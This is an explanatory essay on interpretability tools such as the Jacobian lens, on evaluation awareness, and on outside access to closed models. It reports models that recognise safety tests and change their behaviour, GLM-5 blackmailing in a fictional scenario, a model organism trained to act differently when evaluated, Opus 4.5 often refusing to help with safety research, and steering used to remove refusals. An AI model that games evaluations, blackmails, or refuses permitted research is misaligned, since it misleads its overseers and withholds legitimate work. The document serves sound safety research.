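The derivative measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l and token t would affect the final stream at the same token or a later one, t′. Anthropic averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. If J_l were the identity matrix, the formula would be the ordinary logit lens.

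On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the model worked out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the lens showed "spider". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026) reports that in a broader test of concept swaps, 76 of 192 gave the expected new answer, and doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number to 101.

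Anthropic shared a draft with an outside reviewer, whose team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B before the paper came out. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes this as taking fairly little compute. The number of backward passes needed to compute the lens is roughly the number of prompts times the width of the residual stream. At Gemma 3 27B's width, 1,000 prompts would need about 5.4 million passes, while the 25 prompts the reviewer's team used would need about 134,000. Anthropic's tests had shown that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. The lens is also small, with 29 million numbers per layer at that width, about a hundredth as many as one of Gemma Scope 2's wide SAEs.

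The results on Qwen were similar but not identical. In Claude, swapping an intermediate step such as "France" in the middle layers had more effect than swapping the answer, "Paris", which suggests that the model works out the country first. In some of the prompts that the reviewer checked on Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the evidence for an intermediate step is weaker there. The team also found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, and that suppressing them made the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer calls this new finding preliminary.

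Others have tried the lens on smaller models, with mixed results:

- **Gemma 3 4B:** *J-Space* gave the model the start of a sentence about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22–24, while "spider" became visible in the logit lens only after layer 26.
- **Qwen 2.5 7B:** A commenter on the review used a published lens to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746, where guessing scores about 0.5. A simple method based on word counts scored 0.690, and the difference was too small to pass the test the commenter had set in advance.
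- **GPT-2:** *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one.

The GPT-2 result shows that a researcher shouldn't assume the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in every model, but it doesn't refute the findings on Claude. According to the review, most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from words the model might say later, so testing only the next word would put the lens at a disadvantage. GPT-2 may also be too small to do much reasoning between layers.

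Only Anthropic has been able to run the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 itself, but outsiders have repeated the Jacobian lens method on other model families and found some of the same phenomena. The *Jacobian Lens* folder on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for particular open models, and Neuronpedia displays their readings.

### Tests that a model recognizes

Access to a model's internals matters most when the text it produces is unreliable evidence. For example, a model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and the resulting change in behaviour "evaluation gaming".

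In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an independent safety group, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. According to the system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no white-box access.

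Anthropic could go further because it could suppress the model's awareness of being tested from the inside. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic had already done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAE latents related to evaluations became more active during Sonnet 4.5's later training, and steering against them made the model mention being tested less often. Apollo could have tried the same experiment on Opus 4.6 only if Anthropic had let it change the model's activations.

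Outsiders have tested this method on other models. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering made the model leave out the hints even when the prompt looked like a test. Because the researchers had trained this behaviour in, they knew what the model should do when it believed it was in ordinary use, which nobody knows for Claude.

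A team at the UK AI Security Institute then repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on the open model GLM-5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone. To make a steering vector, the team subtracted the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on another. Some vectors contrasted a test with real use. Others were controls that should have had no effect, such as the difference between a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf.

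Smith reports in a news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, that the bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model wrote that it was in a test and didn't blackmail anyone. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably detected real evaluation gaming, but wanted more evidence.

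This was a useful outside check on closed-model work because it found a weakness in the method without access to Claude. But it doesn't show how large the problem is in Opus 4.6, where only Anthropic can run the bookshelf test.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers who study GLM-5 to learn about Claude use it as a stand-in. Open models are now fairly close in capability to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

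Other measures show a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. None of these comparisons includes models that companies have built but not released.

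The models that researchers examine are often much further behind. A survey in *NNsight and NDIF* found that work on model internals had mostly used models far less capable than the best available. Small models were still common in 2026. The Jacobian lens tests above used models as small as GPT-2, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) ran its main experiments on a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

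Small open models used as stand-ins for closed ones can fail to show the behaviour a researcher is looking for. In 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked for evaluation gaming in open models. They found it in GLM-5 (about 750 billion parameters) and found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 (a trillion), but didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models. A researcher who used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in for Claude might have concluded that models don't recognize tests, or that the methods for detecting this don't work.

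The two large models also differed from each other. GLM-5 behaved differently when it recognized the test, whereas Kimi K2.5 was about as likely to blackmail someone whether or not it mentioned being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a later comparison by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, which measured how often models recognized a test and adjusted their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. These are all very large models, so size alone does not make a model a good stand-in.

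Even successive versions of one closed model can behave differently. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. An open model that resembled GPT-5.5 in this respect would have been a poor basis for predicting GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior a few months later.

Researchers can also train the behaviour they want to study into a small open model, as in the type-hint experiment. Safety researchers call the result a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared several white-box methods on such models and found that the way a model is trained strongly affects how easy it is to interpret. A method that finds a behaviour planted with one training recipe may fail when the behaviour comes from ordinary training.

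Stand-ins work best for testing methods. If the bookshelf vector misleads researchers on GLM-5, they have reason to check for the same problem in other models. Stand-ins can also support claims about mechanisms found in several unrelated families, such as the intermediate steps the Jacobian lens showed in Claude, Qwen and Gemma. They are poor evidence of how often a particular closed model misbehaves or recognizes a test, because these rates vary widely even among large open models.

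The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that some of its transparency research depends on open weights, and notes that developers can't alter or withdraw weights once they are public. Other researchers can therefore rerun a study or check a developer's claims on exactly the same version years later. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that comparisons of open and closed models should account for how much of each model researchers can see. An open model may appear to have more faults only because more people have looked inside it.

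### Open weights that few groups can run

If stand-ins have to be large, many researchers won't have enough memory to run them. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are available, but most university groups can't load them. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and, even at four bits per weight, takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than the memory of NDIF's largest node in June 2026.

Probes need only activations, so they run quickly on vLLM-Lens even for trillion-parameter models. The Jacobian lens is harder to run because it also needs gradients, which fast inference engines don't compute. The reviewer's team fitted one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 processors, but they used only four prompts and didn't check the result thoroughly. For models too large for one machine, the reviewer expects the main difficulty to be getting a backward pass to work at all.

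NLAs take far more memory to train. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Training the verbalizer alone would take about 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model and 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, which is the combined memory of 200 H100s.

More money, better software or a larger shared service could help researchers study an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, but none of these would give them access to Claude's activations. For a closed model, that access requires the developer's cooperation or a law requiring it.

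### Approved analyses on a developer's servers

Developers could open up closed models by offering something like NDIF, as *NNsight and NDIF* encourages them to do. This would be a form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model in controlled ways without receiving its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites several proposals for structured access. In one, from the non-profit OpenMined, a researcher writes code without seeing the real model. The owner reviews the code, runs it and returns the approved results.

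The researcher could develop an analysis on an open model first, as NDIF's users do. If Anthropic ran such a service, outsiders could repeat the 192 concept swaps on Sonnet 4.5 or try the bookshelf vector on Opus 4.6. They could also choose prompts that Anthropic hadn't tried, which a published graph doesn't allow.

Developers' most serious objection is that someone could steal the model. Activations do reveal a lot about the weights. Suppose a service returned the final normalized stream x and all the logits z for Llama 3.1 70B, where

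z = W_U · x

The stream has 8,192 entries, so 8,192 sufficiently different tokens would be enough to solve for the whole unembedding matrix, which has about a billion weights. Activations from every layer would also help a competitor train an imitation of the model one layer at a time.

A service can reduce this risk by returning only summaries, such as the logit lens's top predictions, instead of the residual streams. The developer could also limit how much each user downloads. Running strangers' code beside the model creates another risk, which NDIF also faces. A fixed menu of operations would be safer than arbitrary Python but less flexible. For example, a menu written in 2025 would probably not have included the Jacobian lens.

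Trade secrets are harder to protect. A list of hook points reveals the number of layers and how attention works, and an activation's width reveals the width of the residual stream. Developers could ask researchers to sign confidentiality agreements or hide these details behind general names. Either measure makes it harder to publish enough for others to check the work. As DeepSeek V4 shows, readers can't interpret a logit lens result properly without knowing how many residual streams the model has.

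Users could also misuse interventions, for example by steering a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer can guard against this by approving users, logging their experiments, filtering the text that comes back and closing accounts. These controls make structured access safer in this respect than releasing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that many people could retrain an open model on harmful data or plant a backdoor in it, and that the technical reports for most leading open models don't include tests of such tampering.

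The computing cost depends on the analysis, but for a company that serves millions of users, probe tests like those run with vLLM-Lens would cost very little. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because someone has to review the code, maintain the hooks as the model changes and check what leaves the server. Developers could limit this expense by accepting only a few projects, but they would then be choosing who gets to check their claims.

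### Access for auditors and regulators

A narrower proposal is to give deeper access only to a few trusted auditors. This reduces the risk of theft and misuse, since a developer can vet the auditors and have them work on its premises. In the Opus 4.6 case, for example, permission to read and change activations would have let Apollo try to suppress the model's evaluation awareness instead of examining only its text.

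Developers already give auditors some special access. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant to see whether it would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though the model often refused to help with the research. In a report on cyber testing, UK AISI says that as a trusted partner it can have developers switch off their safety filters. Forkast reports that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework that includes pre-release access for safety tests.

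These privileges let auditors test a model earlier and with fewer restrictions, but a model without filters is still a black box to an auditor who sees only its text. Anthropic's arrangement with the reviewer of the Jacobian lens had a similar limit. The reviewer received a draft of the paper and could suggest alternative explanations, which Anthropic followed up with further experiments on Claude, but the reviewer's own team ran its experiments on Qwen.

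A developer can also set the terms of a voluntary arrangement or end it, which is the main argument for legal powers of inspection. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention activations or weights, so how far a white-box inspection could go depends on what counts as appropriate.

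Regulators with inspection powers rarely have enough specialists to use such access well, and every additional copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. The power to appoint experts partly addresses the shortage of specialists. Inspectors can avoid making another copy by running their analyses on the developer's machines, but they would then need some assurance that the model they are inspecting is the one the public uses. They could get it by comparing the outputs of the two versions on the same prompts.

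Confidential audits may make decisions about a model safer without making research on it repeatable. If an inspector confirms a developer's finding but can't publish the activations or the architecture, other researchers have a second party's word for it but still can't check it themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* also cites work on a possible technical solution, a cryptographic proof called a zkSNARK. A developer could use one to show that a published result came from a particular set of hidden weights. This would rule out a fabricated result or a substituted model, but these proofs currently take far more computation than running the model. They also can't show that an analysis was sound. For example, a valid proof that the bookshelf vector changed GLM-5's behaviour wouldn't explain why it did.
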